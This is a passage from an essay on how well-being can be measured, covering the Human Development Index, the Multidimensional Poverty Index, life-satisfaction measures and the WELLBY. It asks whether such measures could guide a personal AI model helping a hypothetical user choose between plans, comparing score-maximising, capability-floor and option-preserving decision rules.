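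Nussbaum replied to an earlier version of this position in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003). She argues that freedom in general isn't worth promoting, because some freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and some harm other people. Ratti and Graves give the example of being able to become a hitman. Anyone who says that certain capabilities matter more than that one is already making a list, and Nussbaum prefers to publish hers and revise it.

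Her reply seems right for anything that runs on a computer, since a program can only take account of what someone has written down or trained into it. Sen's point still applies to the question of who draws up the list, and his demand for public discussion is hard for a private company to meet.

### The Human Development Index

The economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the Human Development Index (HDI) at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in 1990. Sen helped with it, though he had doubts about reducing so much to a single number. Sen later recalled that Haq wanted a number as crude as national income, because nothing subtler would draw attention away from it.

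The index covers health, education and standard of living. The method, as UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set it out, begins by turning years and dollars into scores between 0 and 1. For each indicator UNDP chooses two "goalposts", a minimum that scores 0 and a maximum that scores 1, and rescales:

score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

UNDP sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. The minimum for schooling is zero. The minimum for income per head is $100 a year, which is low because official figures miss much of what very poor people grow or make for themselves. The maximums are 85 years for life expectancy, 18 years for expected schooling (about a master's degree), 15 years for completed schooling and $75,000 a year for income per head.

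UNDP treats each score as a stand-in for capabilities and assumes that an extra dollar expands them less as a country gets richer. It therefore uses the natural logarithm of income to calculate the income score. Doubling income adds 0.105 to that score, whether income rises from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $20,000 to $40,000.

For example, ETV Bharat's *India Enters High Human Development Category For 1st Time* (2026) lists India's figures from the 2026 report, and the last column applies the 2025 goalposts to them.

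| Indicator | India, 2025 | Minimum | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 72.5 years | 20 | 85 | 0.808 |
| Expected years of schooling | 13 years | 0 | 18 | 0.722 |
| Mean years of schooling | 7.3 years | 0 | 15 | 0.487 |
| National income per head | $10,332 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.701 |

The two schooling scores average 0.604, which is the education score. The final step is to take the geometric mean of the three dimensions, which means multiplying them and taking the cube root:

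HDI = (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

Until 2010 UNDP used the ordinary average at this step. The choice of method matters when a country's scores are uneven. A country that scores 0.5 on everything gets 0.5 either way, but one that scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 and a geometric mean of only 0.36. With the geometric mean, high income can no longer fully compensate for very bad health.

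UNDP's published figure for India is 0.700, and rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the gap. *India breaks into high human development league for the first time* (Mukherjee, 2026) gives India's score for the previous year as 0.699. The increase of 0.001 attracted a lot of attention because it moved India into UNDP's "high" human development category, which starts at 0.700. A minister welcomed the new category as a milestone. Hardly anything about life in India can have changed between the two scores, but categories need boundaries, and some country will always be close to one.

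### What is a year of life worth?

Countries with very different living conditions can have nearly the same score. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Costa Rica has an HDI of 0.833 and Russia 0.832. Life expectancy is 80.8 years in Costa Rica and 73.2 in Russia. But Russia's income per head is $39,222, compared with $23,417 in Costa Rica, and its adults have had about three and a half more years of schooling. The formula must therefore imply some rate at which income and schooling make up for lost years of life.

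Martin Ravallion, a longtime World Bank economist, calculated these rates in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). For example, he calculated how much annual income per head must rise to keep the HDI unchanged if life expectancy falls by a year.

For small changes the answer takes only a few lines. A geometric mean stays the same if one score falls by some percentage and another rises by the same percentage. If life expectancy is L, one year is a fraction 1 ÷ (L − 20) of what a country has above the minimum, so the health score changes by that fraction. If income is g, one more dollar raises the income score by a fraction 1 ÷ (g × ln(g ÷ 100)). Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the number of dollars that offset a year:

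price of a year = g × ln(g ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20)

Here are the results for the countries mentioned so far, along with Benin, which UNDP uses as its own worked example.

| Country | Life expectancy | Income per head | Implied price of a year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin, 2023 | 60.8 | $3,806 | $339 | 8.9% |
| India, 2025 | 72.5 | $10,332 | $913 | 8.8% |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | 80.8 | $23,417 | $2,101 | 9.0% |
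| Russia, 2023 | 73.2 | $39,222 | $4,403 | 11.2% |

In the HDI, a year of life expectancy is worth thirteen times as much in Russia as in Benin. Ravallion, who used the data and goalposts of the 2010 report, found that the value of a year ranged from 51 cents in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries. He pointed out that a poor country's HDI could rise even if its health system collapsed, as long as its economy grew a little.

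Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the revised index at UNDP, answered an earlier version of his paper in *The HDI 2010* (2011). They denied that the index puts a money value on life. They argued that income is in the index only as a stand-in for other capabilities, so the relevant tradeoff is between health and those capabilities and should not be measured in dollars. A dollar expands a poor person's capabilities more than a rich person's, so it takes fewer dollars to match a year of life in Benin than in a rich country, but this does not imply that lives in Benin are worth less.

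This answer works for most of the table. As a share of income, the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy is about the same in Benin, India and Costa Rica. If UNDP combined the same three scores with an ordinary average, the logarithm alone would make that value about 10% of income in every country.

The greater value of a dollar to the poor can't explain why the index valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at fifty-one cents, only 0.3% of income there. The cause is the geometric mean. Zimbabwe's income in that data was $176 and the minimum at the time was $163, so its income score was close to zero and a tiny rise in income increased the score by a large percentage. Lowering only the minimum, to $100, raises the value of a year of life to $3.69, about seven times higher. UNDP chose its minimum with unrecorded farming and home production in mind, and I doubt anyone meant it to affect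 the value of a year of life. Ravallion concludes that the people who build an index should publish the trade-offs it implies, which is hard to dispute.

Defenders can add that no government runs its country by maximising the HDI. An odd trade-off at the bottom of the scale does little damage as long as people use the index to start a debate about why Costa Ricans outlive Russians. But an assistant that chose between plans by their scores would act on every trade-off in the formula, including those nobody had examined.

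### Counting deprivations

UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative have published another index, the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), since 2010. It uses household data and measures only whether people fall below a minimum. The method comes from Sabina Alkire and James Foster's *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011).

Surveyors check each household against ten indicators, each with its own cutoff. The two health indicators are whether anyone is undernourished and whether a child has died in the last five years. The two education indicators are whether anyone has completed six years of school and whether all school-age children attend. The other six cover living standards: cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets.

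Health, education and living standards each carry a third of the total weight, split equally among the indicators in each group. Each deprivation in health or education therefore adds 1/6 to a household's score, and each one in living standards adds 1/18. Everyone in the household counts as poor if the score reaches a second cutoff of 1/3.

Take an invented village with four households and twenty people.

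| Household | People | Deprived in | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Nutrition, cooking fuel, sanitation, housing | 1/6 + 3/18 = 0.33 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | Both education indicators, cooking fuel, electricity, water | 2/6 + 3/18 = 0.50 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | Cooking fuel, sanitation, electricity, housing, assets | 5/18 = 0.28 | No |
| 4 | 5 | Nothing | 0 | No |

Ten of the twenty people are poor, so the headcount ratio H is 0.5. The intensity A is the average score among the poor, counting each person once:

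A = (4 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/2) ÷ 10 = 0.433

MPI = H × A = 0.5 × 0.433 = 0.217

Because the MPI multiplies the headcount by intensity, it rises when poor people become poorer, even if the headcount stays the same. If someone in household 2 also became undernourished, the headcount would stay at 0.5, but intensity would rise to 0.533 and the MPI to 0.267.

Household 3's five deprivations add nothing to the result. If its water supply also failed, its score would reach 1/3 and the headcount would jump to 0.75. Alkire and Foster accept these jumps in order to distinguish people who are poor from people who lack one or two things. The weights are a judgement too. A household in which a child has died, but which lacks nothing else, scores 1/6 and isn't counted as poor. That is defensible when measuring poverty, but would be badly wrong when measuring how the family's year had gone.

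Because the MPI counts deprivations that fall on the same household, it can show poverty that national averages hide. Business Today's *India enters high human development category for first time, ranks 127 globally* reports that 16.4% of Indians are poor by this measure, a figure from the same UNDP report that put the country's average in the "high" category. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060* (2026) puts the global total at about 1.2 billion people in 108 countries and reports that it has risen for the first time since the index began.

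### Achievements instead of options

Both indices mostly record what people have done or obtained, whereas Sen wanted to know what they are able to do. UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) describes the HDI's purpose as measuring "the level of achievements" in its three areas, and years of schooling are functionings in Sen's sense. For the MPI, surveyors record that an adult is undernourished without asking whether she is fasting. The MPI's list of assets includes a bicycle, which counts whether or not anyone in the household can ride it.

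The substitution does little harm in these indices. Very few people choose to be malnourished or to drink dirty water, so when a survey finds people in these conditions, we can safely infer that they had no better option. The inference becomes less safe as people have more options. A woman in a rich city may stop attending an evening course because it closed to her or because she preferred to do something else, and her years of schooling will be the same either way. Similarly, Ana's expected education score under plan A is 0.30 whether or not her school would take her back next term. She has given up the functioning in both cases, but she keeps the capability only if the school would take her back.

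Health economists have tried to ask about capabilities directly. Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast designed a short questionnaire for adults, the ICECAP-A, and described it in *Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults* (2012). They interviewed 36 people in the UK about what mattered in their lives and reduced the answers to five attributes: feeling settled and secure, having love, friendship and support, being independent, achieving and making progress, and having enjoyment and pleasure. For each attribute, respondents pick one of four statements about what they "can" have or are "able" to do, ranging from full capability to none.

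Five questions with four possible answers each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. To value each combination, the researchers showed members of the British public descriptions of lives in these terms and asked which feature was best and which was worst. They used the choices to estimate values on a scale from 0 (no capability on any attribute) to 1 (full capability on all of them). UNDP's weights come from a committee rather than a public survey like this one.

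The questionnaire is closer to Sen's idea than the indices are, and it applies to one person. It covers friendship and independence, which both indices leave out. But a person who has plenty of love will probably say she can have it because she does, so for some attributes the answers may not separate capability from functioning very well. The questionnaire also has the problem that led Sen away from satisfaction. Someone whose family always told her that studying was for other people may honestly report that she can achieve and progress in every way she cares about. An outside observer can check whether a school has a place for her, but not whether she feels able to progress.

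### From a country to one person's week

UNDP has applied capability thinking to AI, though at the scale of countries. AI was the theme of its 2025 report, whose overview is titled *A matter of choice* (2025). According to UNDP's summary (2026), people's choices will determine whether AI drives human progress or deepens inequality. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2025) highlights the hope that AI could "reignite development" after progress had slowed to its lowest rate in 35 years. As in Sen's bicycle example, what a country gains from the technology also depends on its schools, electricity and institutions.

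An assistant can't work out from any of this what to do for Ana on Thursday. Suppose an operator tried to use the HDI for this anyway.

Two of the Human Development Index's four indicators don't describe Ana. Life expectancy at birth estimates how long a newborn would live if today's death rates applied at every age. EdexLive's *India enters high human development category* (2026) explains that expected years of schooling is how long a child starting school now is likely to stay. For the other two indicators, the operator could substitute Ana's own years of completed schooling and income. If her evening course is worth a fifth of a school year, finishing it would raise her schooling score by 0.2 ÷ 15, or about 0.013, whether it leads to a nursing qualification or teaches her nothing new. A 9% pay rise would raise her income score by the same amount.

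The numbers also change too slowly. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by 0.001 in the whole of 2025, and even before 2020 it rose by only about 0.005 a year. Poverty figures can also be years old. India's 16.4% comes from a 2019–21 household survey and had already appeared in the 2023 edition of the MPI. A government planning over decades can tolerate this, but an assistant that rearranges someone's evenings needs to know within weeks whether it has made a mistake.

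For many people who use assistants, the scores would hardly change. A household in Oslo or Toronto will usually have no deprivation on any of the MPI's ten indicators, so its score is already zero and an assistant cannot improve it. The HDI similarly caps average income at $75,000, so further income adds nothing to the scores of the nine countries above that maximum.

The indices also omit many capabilities. Of Nussbaum's ten, the HDI touches on life, health, education and part of control over one's environment, but not friendship, play, safety from violence or planning one's own life. UNDP's latest report gives some reason to doubt that the missing goods rise and fall with the ones included. It introduces a Nature Relationship Index, which is close to Nussbaum's "other species". Countries with low human development score 0.62 on it, and those with very high human development score 0.61.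 If a good is unrelated to the ones in the formula, a high HDI is no evidence that people have it.

The deepest difficulty is that an average describes nobody in particular. As UNDP acknowledges, two countries with the same average achievements get the same HDI however unequally people share them. UNDP publishes an adjusted version that reduces each dimension's score according to how unequal it is. Mukherjee reports inequality of 15.1% in health, 36.9% in education and 36.1% in income for India, which gives

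0.700 × (0.849 × 0.631 × 0.639)^(1/3) = 0.490

This describes the country better but still doesn't describe any person in it. According to UNDP's technical notes, the adjustment doesn't capture whether the people with the least schooling also have the worst health. The MPI does count deprivations that coincide, but it gives every member of a household the same score, so it counts a girl who is kept home from school and her brother who attends as equally poor.

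Differences between populations don't show what will help a particular person. Countries where people spend longer at school have better health and higher incomes, and there is good evidence that schooling is part of the reason. But this course may not help Ana, because she may already know the material or be too tired to learn from it. A government that builds schools can rely on the average because its successes and failures are spread over millions of pupils, but Ana would lose her own evenings if the course didn't help her.

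### What an assistant could borrow

The lists of dimensions transfer well to one person, but the indicators and the trade-offs in these formulas don't. An assistant that checked a plan against health, education, income, friendship, safety and play would be more likely to notice that Ana's overtime falls on the evenings when she sees her sister, which it couldn't learn from her message or payslip alone. It could use the list to decide what to ask Ana, without assigning weights. Sen would have no reason to object to the list if Ana could add to it.

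Conversion factors are useful in the same way. Ratti and Graves propose that people assessing an AI tool look at what has to be true of its users and their surroundings before the tool expands what they can do. An assistant might find Ana a cheaper course across town, but that adds to her options only if the last bus runs late enough for her to get home.

The Alkire-Foster method also works with indicators other than the ten in the MPI. Bhutan has used it since 2010 to calculate a Gross National Happiness Index from interviews with individuals. The index has 33 indicators in nine areas, including how people use their time, their mental health and their ties with neighbours. For each indicator, the researchers set a level they consider sufficient, and anything above it adds nothing to the index. They count a person as happy if she reaches that level in at least 66% of the weighted indicators,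 so she can fall short in some by choice or temperament and still count as happy.

The designers of a measure have less to decide when they set cutoffs than when they set trade-offs between goods. They can say that someone who sleeps four hours a night gets too little sleep without deciding how many dollars make up for a year of life, or how much overtime makes up for a term of study. They still have to choose each cutoff. UNDP's cutoffs, such as six years of schooling and an unshared latrine, are meant for acute poverty, and nearly everyone with a job and an evening course is above them. Nussbaum asks governments to secure a threshold level of each capability, but Ratti and Graves remark that it isn't clear what that level is. An operator who used her idea would have to choose the number.

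## Can people's own reports of how their lives are going serve as the measure?

A committee chose the weights in the Human Development Index, but researchers who study subjective well-being let people weigh the parts of their own lives. If they ask Ana how satisfied she is with her life, she can give her course, her pay and her evenings with her sister whatever importance they have for her, and nobody else has to decide how much overtime makes up for a term of study.

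A report of this kind also differs from a request. Ana asks to leave her course before she knows what life without it is like, but a report six months after leaving would draw on her experience of that life. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for comparing public projects, makes a similar contrast. Economists can ask people what they would pay for something, or ask how satisfied they are with their lives and estimate statistically what raises or lowers their answers. The second method relies on what people have experienced, and they don't have to know what caused their satisfaction.

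In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner argues that well-being consists in being satisfied with one's life, as long as the satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Most economists who use life-satisfaction surveys claim only that the answers are good evidence of how people's lives are going, which an objective list theorist could also accept.

### Feeling, evaluation and purpose

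"How is your life going?" can be about a person's mood, their judgement of their life as a whole, or their sense that what they do is worthwhile. Researchers ask about these separately.

| What they ask about | Instrument | Sample question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent feeling | UK Office for National Statistics | "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" | 0 to 10 |
| Evaluation of life | Cantril ladder | Which step are you on, if the top is the best possible life for you and the bottom the worst? | 0 to 10 |
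| Evaluation of life | Satisfaction with Life Scale | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
| Sense of purpose | PERMA Profiler | "To what extent do you lead a purposeful and meaningful life?" | 0 to 10 |

The psychologist Hadley Cantril devised the ladder, and the World Happiness Report uses it to rank countries. The Satisfaction with Life Scale consists of five statements that Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985. The PERMA Profiler takes its name from the psychologist Martin Seligman's five parts of well-being: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* proposes PERMA as an imperfect but workable standard for AI developers, and warns them not to confuse the measure with well-being itself.

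A person's answers to different questions about their well-being can conflict. In the week of an exam, Ana might say that she felt anxious and unhappy yesterday, but that she is fairly satisfied with her life and finds her studies very worthwhile. An assistant that aimed only to improve her daily mood would have a reason to help her avoid the exam.

### The WELLBY

To compare government policies by their effect on life satisfaction, economists use the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Over a year, raising one person's satisfaction from 6 to 7 produces one WELLBY, and so does raising ten people's satisfaction by a tenth of a point.

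In its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), HM Treasury tells officials to value a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the low end follows the value that officials already put on a year of healthy life, and the high end comes from research on what people would pay for more satisfaction. The guidance is still in use. When a member of parliament asked the Chancellor in June 2026 whether she planned to update it, she referred to the 2021 text and announced no change, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

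The Treasury illustrates the method with two invented programmes for patients in deprived areas. When calculating averages, it counts eight weeks as two months and twelve weeks as three.

| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 8 weeks | 12 weeks, in a group |
| Cost per person | £2,000 | £550 |
| Gain in satisfaction during the support | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gain for the rest of the year | 0.6 | 0.5 |
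| WELLBYs per person | (2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 12 = 0.633 | (3 × 0.7 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 12 = 0.55 |
| Cost per WELLBY | £3,158 | £1,000 |

With £100,000, an official could buy about 32 WELLBYs through programme 1 or 100 through programme 2, so the Treasury favours programme 2. A patient who could have either for free should prefer programme 1, which does slightly more for each person. The extra 0.083 WELLBYs per person are worth £1,083 at the Treasury's valuation but cost another £1,450. An assistant working for the patient and an official spending public money could therefore reasonably make different choices from the same figures.

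Life satisfaction is too coarse to measure the effects of many things an assistant does. The Treasury advises officials to be less confident in estimates of how small changes, such as a few more trips to the cinema, affect satisfaction. It has "almost no confidence" in very small trials of fairly trivial interventions that rely on noisy measures. Moving a dentist's appointment or finding a cheaper bus fare is about as small a change. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommend using the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler to evaluate an assistant across a whole study. They would invite volunteers to answer again days or weeks after a conversation, and would train models on the answers only once researchers had validated them for that purpose. They respond to the objection that such data are noisy and intrusive by arguing that companies already train on engagement, which also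 affects people's lives, and that nobody audits it for those effects.

### What people report in 22 countries

The largest recent survey of this kind is the Global Flourishing Study. For its first wave, researchers questioned 202,898 people in 22 countries (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Flourishing Study*). They asked two questions on each of six subjects: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Each answer was a number from 0 to 10, and a person's flourishing score is the average of the twelve answers.

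That average loses some of the appeal of self-report, because people rate each part of their lives but the researchers decide that the parts count equally. The team published the results with and without the two questions about money worries, and the difference is large for some countries.

| Country | Score without money questions | Rank | Score with them | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 | 1 | 8.10 | 1 |
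| Mexico | 8.19 | 2 | 7.64 | 4 |
| Brazil | 7.63 | 9 | 7.02 | 15 |
| Tanzania | 7.48 | 11 | 7.19 | 9 |
| Sweden | 7.04 | 18 | 7.10 | 13 |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 | 20 | 6.79 | 20 |
| Japan | 5.93 | 22 | 5.89 | 22 |

Brazil falls six places because Brazilians worry a lot about money. Sweden's score hardly changes, but it climbs five places because money worries lower the scores of the countries that were just above it.

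Groups within a population can also score higher on some parts of flourishing and lower on others. Across the 22 countries, older people report higher overall flourishing but rate their physical health lower. Adults who say they were abused as children report less flourishing and less meaning, yet they volunteer and give to charity more. People who often attend religious services report higher flourishing but also more physical pain. An operator that tracked only the average would miss these differences, and an assistant that raised the average might do so by improving the parts that matter least to a particular user.

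In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to compare two questions that might each stand in for all twelve: the ladder and a question about life satisfaction. Satisfaction had the higher average correlation with the other eleven questions in every country. Earlier qualitative research had suggested that the image of a ladder makes people think of money and status, so the team expected the ladder to be more closely related to money worries than satisfaction was. This was true in only 8 of the 22 countries.

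One proposal is to replace the ladder with satisfaction in international rankings, which would probably shift attention from the Nordic countries towards places such as Indonesia and the Philippines. But both questions belong to the same questionnaire as the answers they are supposed to summarise, so the result shows which one better predicts what else people will say about themselves. The strength of that prediction also varies greatly by country. The average correlation between satisfaction and the other eleven answers was 0.72 in Hong Kong and 0.24 in Kenya, where satisfaction is a rather poor guide to the rest.

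These findings come from a single round of interviews, so they cannot show what would make a given person's answers rise. Later rounds should help, though people drop out. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of participants returned for the second wave, with rates from 23.5% in Hong Kong to 90.5% in mainland China. An operator that surveyed its users again would have the same problem, because the users who reply may differ from those who don't.

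### Adaptation

People get used to changes in their lives. In a famous small study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman found that 22 lottery winners rated their happiness at an average of 4.00 on a scale from 0 to 5, while their neighbours averaged 3.82. The average for 29 people paralysed in accidents was clearly lower, at 2.96. The study therefore doesn't prove that everyone returns to where they started, though people often cite it as proof.

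Larger studies that followed people over time also found that adaptation can be incomplete. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues used fifteen years of German data on more than 24,000 people. On average, those who lost a job became less satisfied with their lives and did not fully recover, even after finding another job. So self-reports can still reflect some serious losses years later.

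Someone's answer can return to its old level after a loss for several reasons. She may have built a life as good as the one before, in which case the answer is right. She may have stopped expecting what she lost, as people with adaptive preferences do. Or she may feel worse but now use the numbers differently. In the Global Flourishing Study, employed Americans score 1.50 points higher than unemployed ones, while in Kenya the gap is only 0.09. The gap may be smaller in Kenya because unemployed people there have more support from their families, expect less from a job, or do informal work that the category hides, but we can't tell which from their scores.

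Sumner has a principled reply. He holds that satisfaction counts only when it is autonomous, and a woman whose upbringing taught her to expect nothing does not meet that condition. This protects the theory but somewhat weakens the measure, because an assistant cannot tell from a rating of eight out of ten whether the person's satisfaction is autonomous. It would have to look at her circumstances and ask what options she has had.

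### Stretching the scale

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raise a mathematical objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Suppose that everyone in Town A rates their happiness 6, while half of Town B answers 3 and the other half 8. Town A has the higher average, 6 against 5.5, but this comparison assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large. If an 8 stands for 12 units of happiness, while a 3 and a 6 stand for 3 and 6, Town B has the higher average, 7.5 against 6. Both scorings keep the answers in the same order, so the answers alone cannot show which town is happier on average.

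A town whose answers led at every step of the scale might seem safe. But two people who both answer 6 need not be equally happy, and researchers have to assume something about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Usually they assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and estimate its mean m and standard deviation s. Now stretch the top of the scale by replacing each level of happiness h with e^(ch), where a larger c means more stretching. A group's average becomes

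e^(cm + c²s²/2)

which rises with the spread as well as the mean. If group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the wider spread, group 2 overtakes when

c > 2(m₁ − m₂) ÷ (s₂² − s₁²)

If one group has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, any c above 0.91 reverses their order. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the order. The ranking is secure only when the spreads are exactly equal, which almost never happens. Bond and Lang used this method to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research.

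The proof is correct, so its critics dispute how much stretching is plausible. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argue in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) that many reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it fairly evenly. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that the lower people rated their feelings about a job, a partner or a home, the more likely they were to leave, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. This makes extreme stretching less plausible, though it doesn't prove that each step is an equal amount of well-being. Researchers can also compare medians, which keep their order however the scale is stretched. The Treasury can't use that solution because adding up WELLBYs requires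 equal steps, which its guidance states as an assumption.

The choice of scale also matters for an assistant with one user. Stretching the scale can't turn a rise in Ana's answer from 6 to 7 into a fall, but an assistant that chooses among plans has to deal with chance. Suppose one plan would certainly leave her at 6 and another has an even chance of leaving her at 3 or 8. These plans have the same averages as the two towns, so stretching the scale can reverse their ranking too. To rank them, the assistant needs to know how much better an 8 is than a 6 for her. The obvious way to find out is to ask which risks she would accept, but then it is relying on her preferences again.

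### When a seven changes its meaning

People also differ in how they use rating scales. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Jiannan Zhou gave about 3,350 online workers rating questions designed to have the same correct answer for everyone. The ratings varied substantially, and the variation was related to characteristics such as age or education. Correcting for these differences in scale use changed some standard findings about well-being but not others.

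Comparing Ana only with herself avoids the problem that different people use the scale differently, but her own use of it may shift. Before the course she might compare her life with her relatives' lives, and after a year she might compare it with her classmates'. She could then answer 6 both times even though her life had improved, or give a lower number because she had learned what else was possible. Education is especially likely to change people's standards in this way, so their reported satisfaction is a risky measure of whether it was worthwhile.

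One remedy is to ask her whether her life is better than it was a year ago, so that she applies today's standard to both years. But memory is biased. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik compared how satisfied more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France remembered being with how satisfied they had said they were at the time. Happy people remembered more improvement than there had been, and unhappy people remembered more decline.

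### Do people choose what they expect to satisfy them?

If satisfaction included everything people care about, they would choose whatever they expected to satisfy them most. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones tested this on about 2,700 people in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). One question offered a job paying $80,000 a year with reasonable hours and about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, or a similar job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and six hours of sleep. The researchers asked people which job they would choose and which they expected to give them the better life by measures such as happiness or satisfaction.

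The two answers usually agreed, but the exceptions followed a pattern. Even after the researchers took expected well-being into account, people's choices depended on how they thought each option would affect their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness.

These choices were imaginary, but the same four economists then studied real ones in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their preference rankings of hospital training posts. The rankings implied different trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige, than the students' expectations of well-being did. Life satisfaction and the ladder came closer to the choices than happiness did, which is a reason to prefer evaluations of life to reports of mood.

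Some of the gap may come from people's mistakes, such as overrating prestige or predicting their own satisfaction badly. HM Treasury describes a study for a British water company that used the satisfaction of people whose homes had been flooded with sewage to estimate the loss at about £145,000 per property. When researchers asked customers what they would pay to reduce the risk, the answers implied a loss of only about £101,500. The Treasury thinks the difference may arise partly because the customers were considering a hypothetical risk, while the people in the first group had lived through a flood. In cases like this, satisfaction may well be the better guide.

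But wanting one's family to be happy is not an error. If Ana takes the overtime to pay her brother's rent and correctly expects to be less satisfied, she is making a sacrifice. Someone who follows Hausman in separating preference from well-being can still say that life satisfaction measures how well her life goes for her. But an assistant that tried to maximise her satisfaction would stop her from doing something she cares about more.

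### Which mistakes does each measure make?

Even with a perfect questionnaire, Ana can report on life under plan A only after she has lived it. When she writes to the assistant, it would have to predict her report from the answers of other people who left courses or worked overtime. That prediction would reflect how those people weigh pay against study on average, but the main attraction of self-report was that Ana would do the weighing. The assistant can recover some of this by asking what matters to her. Her later reports remain useful for checking whether a decision worked out, though an assistant scored on her answers may also influence them.

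Self-reports and objective indicators tend to miss different problems. People who have adapted to deprivation may report a good life, and so may people who haven't noticed that they are losing a skill or that something they believe is false. A schooling record, a test or a check of the facts could reveal these problems. But records of schooling, income or blood pressure don't show whether someone finds her work pointless or misses her sister, and she can report both. In the country results, the two kinds of measure sometimes differ widely. Japan has one of the longest life expectancies in the world and the lowest flourishing score of the 22 countries, while Tanzanians, who on average have much less schooling and income than the British, report more flourishing.

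Averaging the two kinds of evidence into a single score would hide disagreements between them, which are often what is most useful for an assistant to know. If Ana says she is content but has turned down every chance to study since she was sixteen, the assistant has a reason to find out whether those chances were really open to her. If all her indicators are good but she says she is miserable, it should ask her what the indicators leave out.

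## How could a capability floor constrain an assistant?

An operator that has chosen a measure can use it as a target or as a constraint. A target always gives the assistant a reason to raise the score, while a constraint only rules out some plans. For example, someone who saves as much as she can treats her savings as a target, while someone who never lets her account fall below a month's rent treats them as a constraint and can otherwise spend as she likes.

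Here are three possible decision rules for an assistant like Ana's.

Maximise a score: choose the plan p with the highest w₁s₁(p) + w₂s₂(p) + w₃s₃(p)

Respect a floor: among the plans where every sₖ(p) ≥ t, choose the one with the highest u(p)

Keep options open: choose the plan p with the highest log₂ N(p)

In these rules, s₁(p), s₂(p) and s₃(p) are Ana's expected scores for income, education and health under plan p, and sₖ(p) is any one of them. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each score counts. The floor is t. How highly Ana herself ranks the plan is u(p), and N(p) is the number of goals she could still reach after it. The logarithm converts N(p) to bits, so each doubling adds one bit.

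With equal weights, an assistant that maximised the score would pick plan B, which averages 0.63, against 0.62 for C and 0.57 for A. It would not consider Ana's request for plan A. Under the floor rule, the assistant would follow her ranking unless the plan she wants fails the test. Under the option rule, it would consider only what she could do next, not her scores or wishes.

### Ana's request at three floors

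A plan meets the capability floor if its lowest score does. In Ana's invented figures, the lowest scores are 0.30 for plan A (education), 0.40 for plan B (income) and 0.60 for plan C (education and health).

| Floor | Plans that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | C | Only the plan she never mentioned is left |
| 0.35 | B and C | The assistant has to ask which of the two she prefers |
| 0.30 | A, B and C | Her request for plan A stands |

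With the floor at 0.50, Ana's wishes make no difference, and the assistant acts as if it were maximising a measure. A person's own choices can affect the plan only if the floor is low enough for several plans to pass.

Floors have one practical advantage over totals: errors matter only when a score is near the floor. Plan B beats plan C on the equal-weight average so narrowly that an error of just over 0.05 in a single score would reverse the result. With a floor of 0.50, every score in the table could be wrong by nearly 0.10 and C would still be the only plan to pass. With a floor of 0.30, however, her education score under plan A is exactly at the floor, so if it is even slightly overestimated, a plan that should fail would pass.

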